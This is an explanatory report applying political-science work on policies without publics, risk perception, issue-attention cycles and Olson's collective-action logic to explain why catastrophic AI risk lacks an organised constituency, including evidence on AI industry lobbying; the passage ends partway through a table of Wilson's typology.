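# Policies with and without publics: why some AI risks lack an organised constituency, and how interest groups form

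## What it means for a policy to have a public

In 1991, Peter May of the University of Washington distinguished policies with publics from policies without them. A policy has a public when organised groups outside government press competing demands about it and some voters pay attention, as happens with pensions, abortion or gun control. Any progress on a policy without a public comes from technical experts and officials, because hardly anyone else is asking for it. The standard example is protection against earthquakes. Scholars have since used May's terms mostly for natural hazards and threats to infrastructure.

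"Public" here means the people a problem affects, once they have noticed it and begun to act on it together. This is close to how the American philosopher John Dewey used the word in the 1920s. A policy can therefore have no public, even in a country of three hundred million people.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because its dangers affect people differently. People already experience, or soon expect, lost jobs, injury to children from chatbots and local harms from data centres. Catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction, is remote from daily life and falls on everyone alike. A public might therefore form sooner around the everyday harms than around the catastrophic risk. The evidence on whether this has happened is easy to misread without some account of how officials make policy when few people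 are paying attention.

### Policy subsystems

A policy subsystem consists of the officials, experts, firms and groups who deal regularly with one policy area, and the bodies in which they do so. The subsystem for children's car seats includes the road-safety agency whose engineers write the crash standard and the committee of legislators that oversees the agency's budget. Manufacturers of seats and of cars send their own engineers to comment on each draft, test laboratories supply figures, and paediatricians and one or two safety charities speak at the hearings. Most of these people know one another from meeting year after year in the same consultations and standards committees. They settle nearly everything about a product that millions of parents buy without having heard of any of them.

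Subsystems exist because attention is scarce. Birkland, Camilleri and Warnement (2014) point out in *Idea Emergence Agenda Change, and Learning* that no institution can follow every problem at once, and they compare choosing problems for wider attention to triage. The problems that aren't chosen stay with the specialists.

American writers of the mid-twentieth century described closed triangles, also called iron triangles or subgovernments, in which a government agency, a congressional committee and an industry each supplied what the other two needed. Baumgartner and Leech (2000), in *Where is the Public in Public Policy?*, explain that the participants kept quiet because they all feared losing the benefits if Congress as a whole, or the wider public, joined the dispute. Hugh Heclo argued in 1978 that Washington no longer worked this way. He saw looser issue networks, which were large, shifting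 sets of people brought together by their knowledge of a subject and controlled by nobody.

Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, which dates from the 1980s, sorts participants in policymaking into coalitions of groups, officials and experts who share core convictions about a policy and coordinate over years. According to Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a policy area usually has two to four such coalitions, with "policy brokers" mediating between them. British and European researchers developed a parallel vocabulary of policy communities and policy networks in the late 1970s. Richardson, in *Government, Interest Groups and Policy Change*, argues that this vocabulary emphasises stability and so fits poorly with the upheavals in Western European policy during the 1980s and 1990s.

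On any of these accounts, a subsystem can run for decades without voters taking an interest. E. E. Schattschneider described in 1960 how an issue spreads beyond the subsystem. A participant who is losing appeals to people outside, more groups join, newspapers cover the issue, and politicians begin to think about the next campaign. The participants who were winning have an incentive to keep the conflict small.

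Bringing an issue to public attention has probably become harder. Baumgartner and Leech sorted the business of the US Congress into 225 subjects and counted how many received at least five hearings in a year. Before the mid-1960s about 60 did; by the 1980s more than 120 regularly did, although part of the rise reflects a larger number of hearings overall. Baumgartner and Leech conclude that this fuller agenda makes public involvement in the typical issue less likely, because more subjects compete for attention. The public participates in only a tiny fraction of the issues on which the government acts each year, so by their account it is normal for a policy to have no public, even though the policies that fill the news do.

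### May's continuum

In *Reconsidering Policy Design*, May (1991) wanted scholars who studied how governments set policy goals, choose instruments and assign the work to take more account of the political environment in which policies are designed. He placed policies with publics and policies without them at two ends of a continuum, so a policy area can have more or less of a public. He contrasted the two ends by the difficulties of designing a policy, the difficulties of carrying it out, and the opportunities to learn from experience.

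Technical difficulty helps to keep a policy without a public. Birkland and colleagues, citing May's article, observe that some technical policies stay within particular scientific communities, which inhibits groups from mobilising. Two decades later, in *Policies Without Publics*, May and Koski (2013) described such policies as dealing with problems that attract neither widespread attention nor the concerted involvement of organised interests. Their examples are the loss of biological diversity, threats to cyber security and critical infrastructure, and potentially catastrophic natural disasters. They name two obstacles to policy on these problems. The first is that politicians have little incentive to act, so nothing builds momentum. The second is that the consequences are distant in time and possibly widespread, which leaves much uncertain about what the government should do.

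When organised groups compete over a policy, its designer has to find terms that enough of them will accept, but when nobody is asking for the policy, the designer has to create some of the demand. *Addressing public risks* (May 1991) describes how federal earthquake policy in the United States faced a population that knew of the risk in general but was indifferent to it. The policy tried to get round this indifference by building commitment among local governments.

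Implementation then depends on whether the commitment is real. *Policy Design and Implementation Perspectives*, May's summary of twenty years of work on natural hazards, describes a mismatch between levels of government. The national government wants communities to reduce their exposure, if only because it pays for much of the relief after a disaster. But local governments and private owners have to take the steps, and they give the matter low priority and often lack the money. May judges the gap between policy on paper and policy in practice to be as wide in this field as in any. Grants do not easily close the gap, because the places that apply already have the capacity to do so, and the laggards fall further behind. Hazard policy also lacks a partial remedy that policies with a public have, which is a group that fought for the rule and is likely to notice and complain when nobody enforces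 it.

Learning also depends on fewer people when a policy has no public. Such policies rely on technical expertise to advance, in Birkland's formulation, so a government learns from experience only where a body of experts exists to draw the lesson and keep pressing it. To identify these experts, May and Koski examined 1,112 testimonies from 204 congressional hearings on protecting US critical infrastructure between 1995 and 2009. Federal officials testified most often, but they mainly reported on existing programmes. Researchers, industry representatives and other experts outside government did more to define the problem and propose solutions. A small number of "hyper-experts", who testified repeatedly in different settings over the years, gave the discussion what consistency it had. *Issue expertise in policymaking* (May, Koski and Stramp, 2016), which also drew on testimony about critical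 infrastructure, likewise found that the bureaucracy was an important conduit of information but not a primary source of expertise.

A few well-placed people can shape a policy that has no public, and they may do it well. In *The Politics of Expertise*, Posner and Conlan describe an "expert pathway", where professional knowledge and technical feasibility become the standard that every proposal has to meet. An issue on that pathway does not need broad public support. But the arrangement is fragile, because when a handful of regular witnesses hold so much of an area's memory, a change of job or funder can alter what legislators hear, and no outside group is watching closely enough to object.

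The absence of a public also creates a problem that has more to do with legitimacy than with results. May points out that nobody can decide on technical grounds alone what level of risk is acceptable. The decision requires a value judgement, which is a reason for a public process, but it also requires knowledge of probabilities, costs and engineering, which is a reason to defer to experts. When a policy has no public, experts tend to settle both the value question and the technical one because nobody else takes part.

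### Opinion, salience, organisation and votes

People who say an issue "has public support" or "has no constituency" often conflate four conditions that can occur separately. This report arranges the conditions as a ladder, which is its own device and not May's, and later sections use it to classify polls, organisations and election results.

| Rung | What is true of the people on it | What would show it |
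|---|---|---|
| Opinion | They have a view when somebody asks for one | Answers to a survey question about the issue |
| Salience | They weigh the issue heavily against other issues | Answers to a question about the most important problems facing the country |
| Organisation | They belong to, work for or pay for groups that press their view | Members, staff, budgets, lobbying records |
| Electoral effect | Politicians gain or lose by how they treat the issue, or expect to | Votes that shift, campaign money, candidates who change position |

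Parents would probably say yes if a pollster asked whether car seats should pass a tougher crash test. That puts them on the lowest rung, opinion, but a legislator learns almost nothing from it, because few of them would mention car seats if asked what worried them most about the country. May describes the American attitude to earthquakes as indifference despite general awareness, which fits people who have an opinion on an issue that isn't salient to them. Even a large survey majority in favour of a measure is evidence only of opinion.

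Salience doesn't automatically lead to organisation either. People may care a good deal about an issue and still leave the work to others, since each will benefit whether or not they contributed. Political scientists call this free riding. It explains why many people can feel strongly about an issue without any group lobbying on their behalf.

Some groups can organise without public attention. A trade association has few members, who know what they want and can hire staff without persuading voters. William Browne's study of American farm policy, which Baumgartner and Leech discuss, covered 402 issues and found that 92 percent of them affected only one commodity, product or stage of the food chain. The groups involved sought out such issues and tried to avoid conflict over them. They were organised around issues with little public salience, and they preferred it that way. Baumgartner and Leech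 caution that farming may be a special case, because most of those involved agree that farm programmes are a good thing. But the pattern shows why the presence of lobbyists in a policy area is poor evidence that the area has a public.

The rungs also support one another. Ken Kollman examined the tactics of 50 interest groups on 77 policy issues and found, as Baumgartner and Leech report, that groups were more likely to take a dispute outside Washington when general opinion was already on their side. A favourable poll therefore helps anyone who can organise around it. At the top of the ladder, a credible threat of defeat can have the same effect as an actual defeat, because politicians act on what they hope or fear from the next campaign.

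People on both of the top two rungs form a mobilised constituency. They share a concern, are organised around it, and can reward or punish decision-makers for how they treat it. This is a stricter test than May's, since a policy can have something of a public, with active groups on several sides and a few attentive voters, well before any politician loses a seat over it.

### Who gains when no public is watching

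The best-known answer is Pepper Culpepper's argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best when an issue has low salience. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which mattered greatly to managers and hardly at all to voters. Politicians had little to gain from mastering the subject, so they deferred to the people who already had, and managers usually got the rules they wanted. Expertise and access counted for less when such questions became salient.

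Older American research points the same way. Baumgartner and Leech argue that a narrow group will struggle if its request attracts rival groups and press coverage, unless its position happens to be popular. The same group may have considerable influence if it asks for a few lines of legislative text while few others are paying attention. Studies of political action committees, through which American interest groups give money to candidates, find that donations are more effective on issues the general public is ignoring. Researchers who studied subgovernments tended to call interest groups powerful, while those who studied donations tended to doubt it. Baumgartner and Leech attribute much of this disagreement to the choice of cases, since conflict stayed restricted in nearly all the subgovernment cases but had often widened in the donation cases.

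Baumgartner and Leech concede that public campaigns have sometimes produced policies of questionable benefit, citing the American fight over catastrophic health insurance in 1989. They still favour more public exposure, because the alternative is a lobbying system in which business and professional interests heavily outnumber everyone else.

Culpepper's quiet politics also differs from the far end of May's continuum, where a policy has no public. No organised interest takes part there, and the danger is neglect. Quiet politics involves one organised side, and the danger is that it writes the rules. Voters can't easily tell the two situations apart because they hear nothing in either case. The difference matters a great deal for AI, since the companies that build it are wealthy, expert and present in every capital where governments discuss it.

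*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on that point. It reports 17 interviews that the lead author held with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (lobbying in the ordinary sense) in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the control of information in 9.

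Agenda-setting here means shaping what officials think the question is. The interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China, or that governments had to choose between safety and innovation. They also described workshops at which industry framed which harms deserved attention. Voluntary safety commitments could have the same effect by giving regulators a template to start from later. A former congressional staffer complained that companies like to argue over technical detail, where they have the advantage. A British think-tank expert almost explicitly made the connection with publics, saying that many groups have a stake in AI as a political question, and that treating it as a technical discipline excludes most of them from the discussion. On this view, an industry can help cause the absence of a public.

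The study also provides evidence against the simple story that companies write the law. Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already in a state of regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. They worried about its direction, and the majority feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, though that is the version of capture most common in public argument. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable, especially because it gives regulators technical expertise.

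Seventeen interviews can show which channels informed people noticed, but not how much any channel changed a law, and the prepared table may have prompted some of the answers. The experts' view of lobbying has some outside support. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, with industry employing 85 percent of them. The answers about money are the most out of date. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were an important channel, although one pointed to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to what it considered misguided regulation. The interviews took place before the 2024 and 2026 elections, and the experts described a contest that was still mainly over what officials believed.

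### Designing for governments that are not interested

Supporters of a cause that has experts but no public can try to build a public or manage without one. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, argues for doing both. Whittlestone starts with how quickly official interest had faded. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the same series of meetings had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

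One of her proposals is the familiar one of making better arguments, either to decision-makers or to a wider public that might then put pressure on them. She thinks this reasonable but limited, since it assumes that important people would care more if only they knew more. Another is to take the level of interest as fixed and to design measures that reduce AI risk while also serving goals that politicians already have. Her examples are concrete:

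- A government that wants growth may pay for AI-enabled vaccine development, which would also help against a pathogen that somebody had engineered with AI.
- A government that cares about national security or innovation may fund a public body to track what AI systems can do, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute.
- Almost any government has reason to prepare for a wave of cyberattacks on its infrastructure, and the same preparations would help it to spot the early signs of something worse.

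She says the measure must genuinely serve the other goal, because advocates who disguise safety policy as something else lose their integrity. Finally, she proposes preparing plans, including some for regulation that no government would adopt today, so that they are ready when interest returns, perhaps after an incident or a startling new capability.

This is May's problem of design in a new setting, and the proposal addresses one of the two obstacles that May and Koski identified, the lack of momentum. A minister who gains nothing from reducing a remote risk may gain something from a vaccine programme. The method suits a field whose experts already have access to officials, and it does not require members or votes.

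However, its reach is narrower than it looks. Monitoring, defensive technology and crisis planning all require little of the companies. A rule that delayed the release of a profitable system, or stopped its training, would impose a cost on a well-organised industry, and it is hard to think of an existing government goal that such a rule would serve equally well. Measures that rely on existing government priorities can also lose support when the minister or the priority changes, with no group outside government to defend them. Growth and national security are two of the themes that Wei and colleagues' interviewees heard companies press on policymakers, so an expert who designs policies around what governments already want may be following an agenda that the industry helped to set.

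## Why remote, costly and abstract risks attract few people

Whittlestone's proposals mostly treat public indifference as something to work around. Researchers have looked for the causes of this indifference since the 1970s, mainly by studying floods, earthquakes and pollution. Public demand for policy tends to be weak when a danger is remote (far in the future or without precedent), when prevention is costly and must be paid for immediately, or when the danger is so abstract that people can't picture a victim, a culprit or a place. Catastrophic AI risk has all of these properties to some degree, although some matter less than they first appear to.

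### Remote harms

Most people would rather suffer a loss later than now, and economists measure this preference with a discount rate. At a yearly rate r, a harm of size H that is t years away has a present value of H/(1 + r)^t. At 4 percent, $100 of damage fifty years from now counts for about $14 today, and at 7 percent for about $3. In experiments, people often discount steeply over the first months or years and more gently after that. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often write it as H/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. This pattern helps explain why a town may sincerely intend to pay for flood defences next year and then postpone them when the time comes.

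Discounting explains indifference only to harms that people expect to be distant. Somebody who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within five years should still give the harm more than four-fifths of its full weight when discounting at 4 percent a year. The obstacle for such a short forecast is that people may not believe the date. Research by Bruce Tonn, cited in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), suggests that people do not expect a threat to humanity's existence to materialise in the next 500 years.

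One reason for disbelief is that people estimate how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973. They named this habit availability. When Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues later asked Americans how often various causes kill, respondents thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which actually killed roughly fifteen times as many. Unlike accidents, most deaths from disease don't make the news. People have no examples at all to recall of an unprecedented catastrophe. Nathan and Hyams point out that anyone who judges probability by counting past cases will underrate human extinction, because no one could be alive to have recorded a case.

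The experts and officials who work on policies without publics may also be waiting for a disaster before they act. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several described the governance of catastrophic risk as reactive and said that better systems arrive only after a disaster of some size. The researchers found their interviewees through contacts and referrals, so the interviews cannot show how common this view is.

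Even a danger with plenty of precedents can seem remote to the people who live with it. *Americans focus on responding to earthquake damage, not preventing it* describes a survey of 855 residents of California, Oregon, Washington, Alaska and Hawaii. Motta and the engineer Andrew Rohrman asked each person to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, of a catastrophic earthquake where they lived within twenty years, and compared the answers with seismologists' measurements for the same postal area. The two were only modestly related. People around San Francisco Bay thought they were in about as much danger as people in north-eastern Oregon did, though large earthquakes are very unlikely there. Residents of dangerous areas who recognised the danger were more supportive of stricter building codes and limits on construction. Informing people might therefore help to build a public, but the survey was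 done at only one point in time, and people who already favour regulation may be more willing to believe in the risk.

### Paying now for something that does not happen

When a levee holds, the residents behind it have an ordinary week, and nobody can show them the flood they would otherwise have had. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured what this does to votes. They combined election returns, federal spending and disaster damage for American counties, leaving out Alaska, at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief meant money spent after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness meant money spent beforehand, on flood control or earthquake planning for example. In simplified form, their model was:

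vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + b₁(damage) + b₂(relief) + b₃(preparedness) + b₄(previous vote share)

They measured spending over the three years before each election as the logarithm of one plus dollars per head. The county effect controls for permanent differences between counties, such as their usual exposure to storms, and the year effect controls for national conditions, such as the state of the economy.

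Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. When a county's relief rose from $1 to $10 a head, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. They estimated that each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Federal spending fitted these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

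The neglected spending on preparedness was apparently the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra spending cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49 million in damage, a saving of $7.37 for each dollar. To include later cycles, they assumed that money could otherwise earn 4 percent a year and that defences lose 6 percent of their effectiveness a year. On those assumptions, each dollar saves about $15 in total.

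The $15 figure is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The standard error on the 0.105 implies that each dollar spent saves between about $1.60 and $13 in the first cycle, so even the low end exceeds the spending. The figure is also an average over past projects, and a government that has already built the most urgent defences should expect a smaller saving from the next one.

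Healy and Malhotra found little sign of ordinary short-sightedness, despite the word "myopic" in their title. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president began and finished them within one term. Large projects earned no more votes than small ones. The best-supported explanation was that voters reward money paid to them personally. Payments to individuals won votes, but collective relief such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward prevention that reached them as a cheque. Most measures against catastrophic AI risk would resemble the levee, since they would protect everyone without paying anyone personally.

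Politicians sometimes fund prevention, and even overspend on it. Healy and Malhotra give the example of airport security after the attacks of September 2001, a measure every passenger sees. Another of their examples is Project Impact, a late-1990s programme that gave 57 American communities grants to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. The Democrats held the presidency, and the change in their vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in the participating counties than elsewhere. Something else about the chosen places may account for the difference, but both examples suggest that governments can make prevention visible enough to matter politically.

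### No victim, no culprit, no place

Charities have long raised money by showing donors one child instead of a statistic. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people who read about a hungry girl donated about twice as much as people who read figures on hunger affecting millions. A large replication published in 2023 found no such effect, so the result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Judgements about extinction are better evidence that numbers fail to move people. Nathan and Hyams cite work by Stefan Schubert and colleagues suggesting that people do not see human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors, although for many advocates that difference is the main reason to care about catastrophic AI risk.

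A culprit may matter more than a victim. Stone (2022), in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, an essay that first appeared in 1989, argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem when people come to believe that somebody caused it and could have done otherwise. Advocates and their opponents therefore fight over the cause. Deborah Stone, an American political scientist, sorted their stories by whether anyone directed the action and whether anyone intended the result:

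| Story | Action | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody directed it | Nobody intended it | A hurricane |
| Intent | Somebody chose it | Somebody wanted it, or knowingly accepted it | A firm that pollutes to save money |
| Inadvertence, including negligence | Somebody chose it | Nobody intended it | A builder who ignores a warning about the soil |
| Mechanical cause | A machine, or people acting like one, carried it out | Somebody designed it to happen | A rule that officials apply without judgement |

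The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* likewise uses natural disasters as its example of accident and a polluting company as an example of intent. Accident is the weakest story for an advocate because it leaves nobody to blame or regulate. Negligence is much stronger, and an earthquake can become a story of negligence once people ask who approved the building that fell. Stone thought complicated explanations were of little use in politics because a harm with many causes offers no obvious person to hold responsible or place to intervene.

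Catastrophic AI risk is less abstract than earthquake risk in that people can identify companies to blame. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and some of their leaders have publicly warned of the danger, which comes close to a case for negligence. But the catastrophe has not happened, so advocates have to persuade people of both the harm and the companies' fault. Those who campaign about a chatbot that hurt a particular child start with an established harm.

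### How attention fades

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a domestic problem typically rises suddenly, lasts briefly, and fades while the problem is still largely unsolved. He divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. At first, only the people the problem hurts, or a few specialists, notice it. Then some event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can fix the problem. Next, people learn what a remedy would cost and who would have to give something up. Their interest then declines, often because a newer problem has arrived. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

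According to Simonpoli's (2023) study guide for the London School of Economics, Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people suffer much less from it than some minority does, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful few, and it isn't exciting enough to stay in the news. Catastrophic AI risk fits this list only partly. Powerful companies profit from the activity that creates it, but the danger falls on everyone alike, and it is dramatic. Still, as with the issues Downs expected to fade, most people have nothing in their daily lives to remind them of it.

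Concern about flood protection faded in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, the year after the hurricane flooded the city, 30 percent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent called hurricane protection their top concern. The figures are not quite comparable, because the first counts two choices and the second counts one, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

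Downs based his cycle on observation, without measuring anything. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on government activity by recording 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, including defence, welfare and education, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. Downs had expected activity to stay higher, and it seems to do so because agencies outlive the excitement that created them. Environmental policy, Downs's own example, peaked in the last decade of the data, so Peters and Hogwood could not check what followed.

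Opinion polls fill some of that gap. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a review by an American research institute, found that few people still named pollution among the country's biggest problems, although support for protecting the environment persisted. On the ladder in the previous section, this is a fall in salience but not in opinion. Brief public attention can therefore greatly help a neglected policy if it leads to an agency or a law that outlasts it.

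### Dread, and what it predicts

The best-known research on perceived danger suggests that people will care about catastrophic AI risk, contrary to the discussion so far. From the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues in Oregon asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary and whether scientists understood the effects. Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* summarised one such study, of 81 hazards, in which the ratings clustered into two main factors.

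The first factor was dread. Hazards scored high on it if people saw them as uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic, involuntary, unfair in whom they hurt, and dangerous to future generations. The second was the unknown, which covered hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood by science, and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both factors and bicycles low on both. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. The unknown factor was less closely related to the demand for regulation. Experts' risk ratings followed expected yearly deaths much more closely than laypeople's did. In an earlier comparison of 30 activities and technologies, experts ranked nuclear power twentieth in risk, while members of the League of Women Voters ranked it first.

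Catastrophic AI risk meets nearly every condition on both of Slovic's lists, so by his measure it should alarm people more than almost anything else. Delay and unfamiliarity, which should make people indifferent, appear on his second list as qualities of a frightening hazard.

Part of the contradiction arises because the respondents were rating hazards that a researcher had put in front of them, so their answers are evidence of opinion but little evidence of salience. The strong relationships are also between average ratings of hazards. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the same qualities explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. And a person who hears "AI" may think first of a program that drafts emails, which is familiar, voluntary and easy to switch off. That product belongs near the bicycle's end of the scale, although the term "AI" also covers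 a danger near the reactor's end.

Even with these qualifications, polls find a good deal of worry about AI. The puzzle is why it seldom leads to action.

### Why alarm stops short of action

One popular explanation is that people can only worry about so much at once. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in 1991 that emotional resources for coping are limited, and the psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea into a "finite pool of worry", in which concern about one hazard displaces concern about another. Her evidence included farmers in Argentina who grew more worried about politics and less worried about the weather, although the risk from the weather had not fallen. Concern about climate change also fell in the United States and Europe after the financial crisis of 2008. If the idea is right, people will almost always worry more about rent and wages than about a remote danger.

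The COVID-19 pandemic provided a harder test, because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues found in 2021 that British concern about climate change had barely moved. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about the climate. Attention did shrink, as public discussion of climate change fell while discussion of the virus grew. The earlier drop after 2008 may be partly due to a similar loss of attention, or to people adjusting their beliefs because the economy seemed unable to afford the remedy.

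Concerns therefore seem to crowd each other out more in newspapers and legislatures than in people's minds. Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk anticipated this in 1988 with a model in which social problems compete for places in public arenas, each with a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has a fixed number of front pages, and a legislative committee has a fixed number of hearing days. Somebody can fear an AI catastrophe for years without a reporter or politician asking about it. Limited space in these arenas explains low salience better than a limited capacity for worry does, and it changes advocates' task to winning space for a concern that people already have.

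Another explanation is that frightened people are more likely to act when they see something useful to do. Kim Witte, an American researcher on health communication, argued in 1992 that fear leads people to protect themselves when they believe a remedy works and that they can carry it out. Otherwise they tend to manage the fear itself, by avoiding the subject or denying the danger. A 2015 review of more than a hundred papers, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, found that frightening messages generally change attitudes and behaviour, and are more effective when they also tell people how to respond. It found no sign that such messages backfire, which counts against the stronger claim that fear stops people from acting. Most of the studies concerned personal choices such as health checks, where people can carry out the remedy themselves.

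A household in an earthquake zone can bolt its bookcases to the wall, and one on a flood plain can buy insurance, though many don't. Healy and Malhotra cite figures showing that only 20 to 27 percent of households in high-risk American flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997. There is no equivalent precaution against catastrophic AI risk. Almost anything a worried person might do, such as writing to a legislator or joining a group, is political and works only if many others do the same. Advocates can address the part of the problem that Witte identified by telling people what to do. But a person who knows which group to join, and believes it could succeed, may still free ride.

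## Why a shared interest does not organise itself

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free riding usually keeps members of a large group from acting together, even if they all want the same thing, agree on how to get it, and would gain from the effort. Many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would organise when they needed to. Olson thought this confused the interest of the group with the interest of each member.

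### The sum that each member does

Olson's argument begins with the kind of benefit that groups seek. A law against air pollution cleans the air for the people who campaigned for it and for the people who stayed at home. Olson called this a collective good, meaning that once some members of a group have it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the rest. Contributing to the campaign has a private cost, however, in money or free evenings. And in a large group, one person's contribution hardly alters the outcome. A self-interested member therefore contributes only if

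Δp × b > c

where Δp is the change that the contribution makes to the chance of success, b is what success is worth to that member, and c is the cost of contributing.

Suppose a change in the law is worth $50 million to the group that wants it. A campaign costing $2.5 million would raise its chance of passing by 50 percentage points, and every dollar is equally effective. The group could be a trade body of five equal firms or a public of a million people.

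| | Five firms | A million people |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success to each member (b) | $10 million | $50 |
| Each member's share of the cost (c) | $500,000 | $2.50 |
| Effect of one share on the chance of success (Δp) | 10 percentage points | 0.00005 percentage points |
| Expected gain to the member who pays it (Δp × b) | $1 million | $0.000025 |

The campaign is an equally good investment for both groups, since $2.5 million buys an expected $25 million. But each member collects only their own share of what their contribution achieves. Each firm can expect $2 back for every dollar it spends, so it contributes. Each citizen would pay $2.50 for an expected gain of one four-hundredth of a cent, so none contributes. When members share the gains equally, contributing is worthwhile only if each dollar returns more dollars to the group than the group has members. Here each dollar returns $10,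 which is enough for five firms but far too little for a million citizens.

Olson called a group like the five firms "privileged", because at least one member would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. With twenty equal firms, each would get back only 50 cents on the dollar, so none would pay alone. But twenty firms can see who hasn't paid and can bargain over how much each should pay, and Olson thought groups of this size might succeed or fail. In a group of a million, nobody notices a missing contribution. Olson called such groups "latent", because they have power they seldom use.

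Even small groups tend to do less than would be best for them. Later dollars usually buy less than the first ones did. A firm that gets a fifth of the benefit will stop spending once another dollar brings the industry less than $5, because the firm's own share is then less than $1. The industry would still gain from any further dollar that brought it more than $1. If one firm has much more at stake than the others, it may pay for nearly everything while they contribute nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

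If everyone stayed out of a campaign, it would fail and everyone would lose. Olson argued that staying out is still sensible for each person, because one person's decision to stay out does not cause others to do the same. He pointed to taxation as evidence. People feel strongly about their countries and benefit from law and order, but no major state in modern history had supported itself on voluntary contributions.

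Larger groups are also harder to organise, because somebody has to find the members, settle who pays what, and hire staff before any lobbying begins. Olson concluded that a latent group needs selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A union may be able to make membership a condition of the job. A motoring club can offer roadside repairs only to its members and spend part of their subscriptions on lobbying for better roads. In Olson's view, the political power of most large organisations was a by-product of activities other than lobbying.

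Olson's argument suggests that causes do better when an existing organisation can adopt them. A union that already collects dues can campaign about AI and jobs without recruiting anyone, and a parents' association can do the same about chatbots. But catastrophic AI risk is not the particular concern of any group that people have already joined for other reasons. The companies that build the most capable systems are few and have a great deal at stake, so he would expect them to organise first.

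### Four kinds of politics

If small groups with large stakes organise first, the politics of a proposal should depend on who benefits from it and who bears the costs. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson turned this idea into a classification. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, a guide to the 1980 book of that name, describes how Wilson sent students to study government agencies in the late 1970s. He wanted to test economic theories of regulation, chiefly the theory that industries capture their regulators, which he thought misguided. He concluded that capture is likely under one pattern of costs and benefits and much less likely under the others.

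The first example in each cell of the table below comes from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a set of teaching notes from Stanford's Graduate School of Business. This report adds the AI examples.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: telecommunications; a copyright rule for AI training; a data-centre permit | Entrepreneurial politics: closing a tax loophole; a frontier safety law |
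| Costs spread over many | Client politics: river and harbour works; a federal ban on state AI laws | Majoritarian politics: increases in welfare; retraining for any worker who loses a job to AI |

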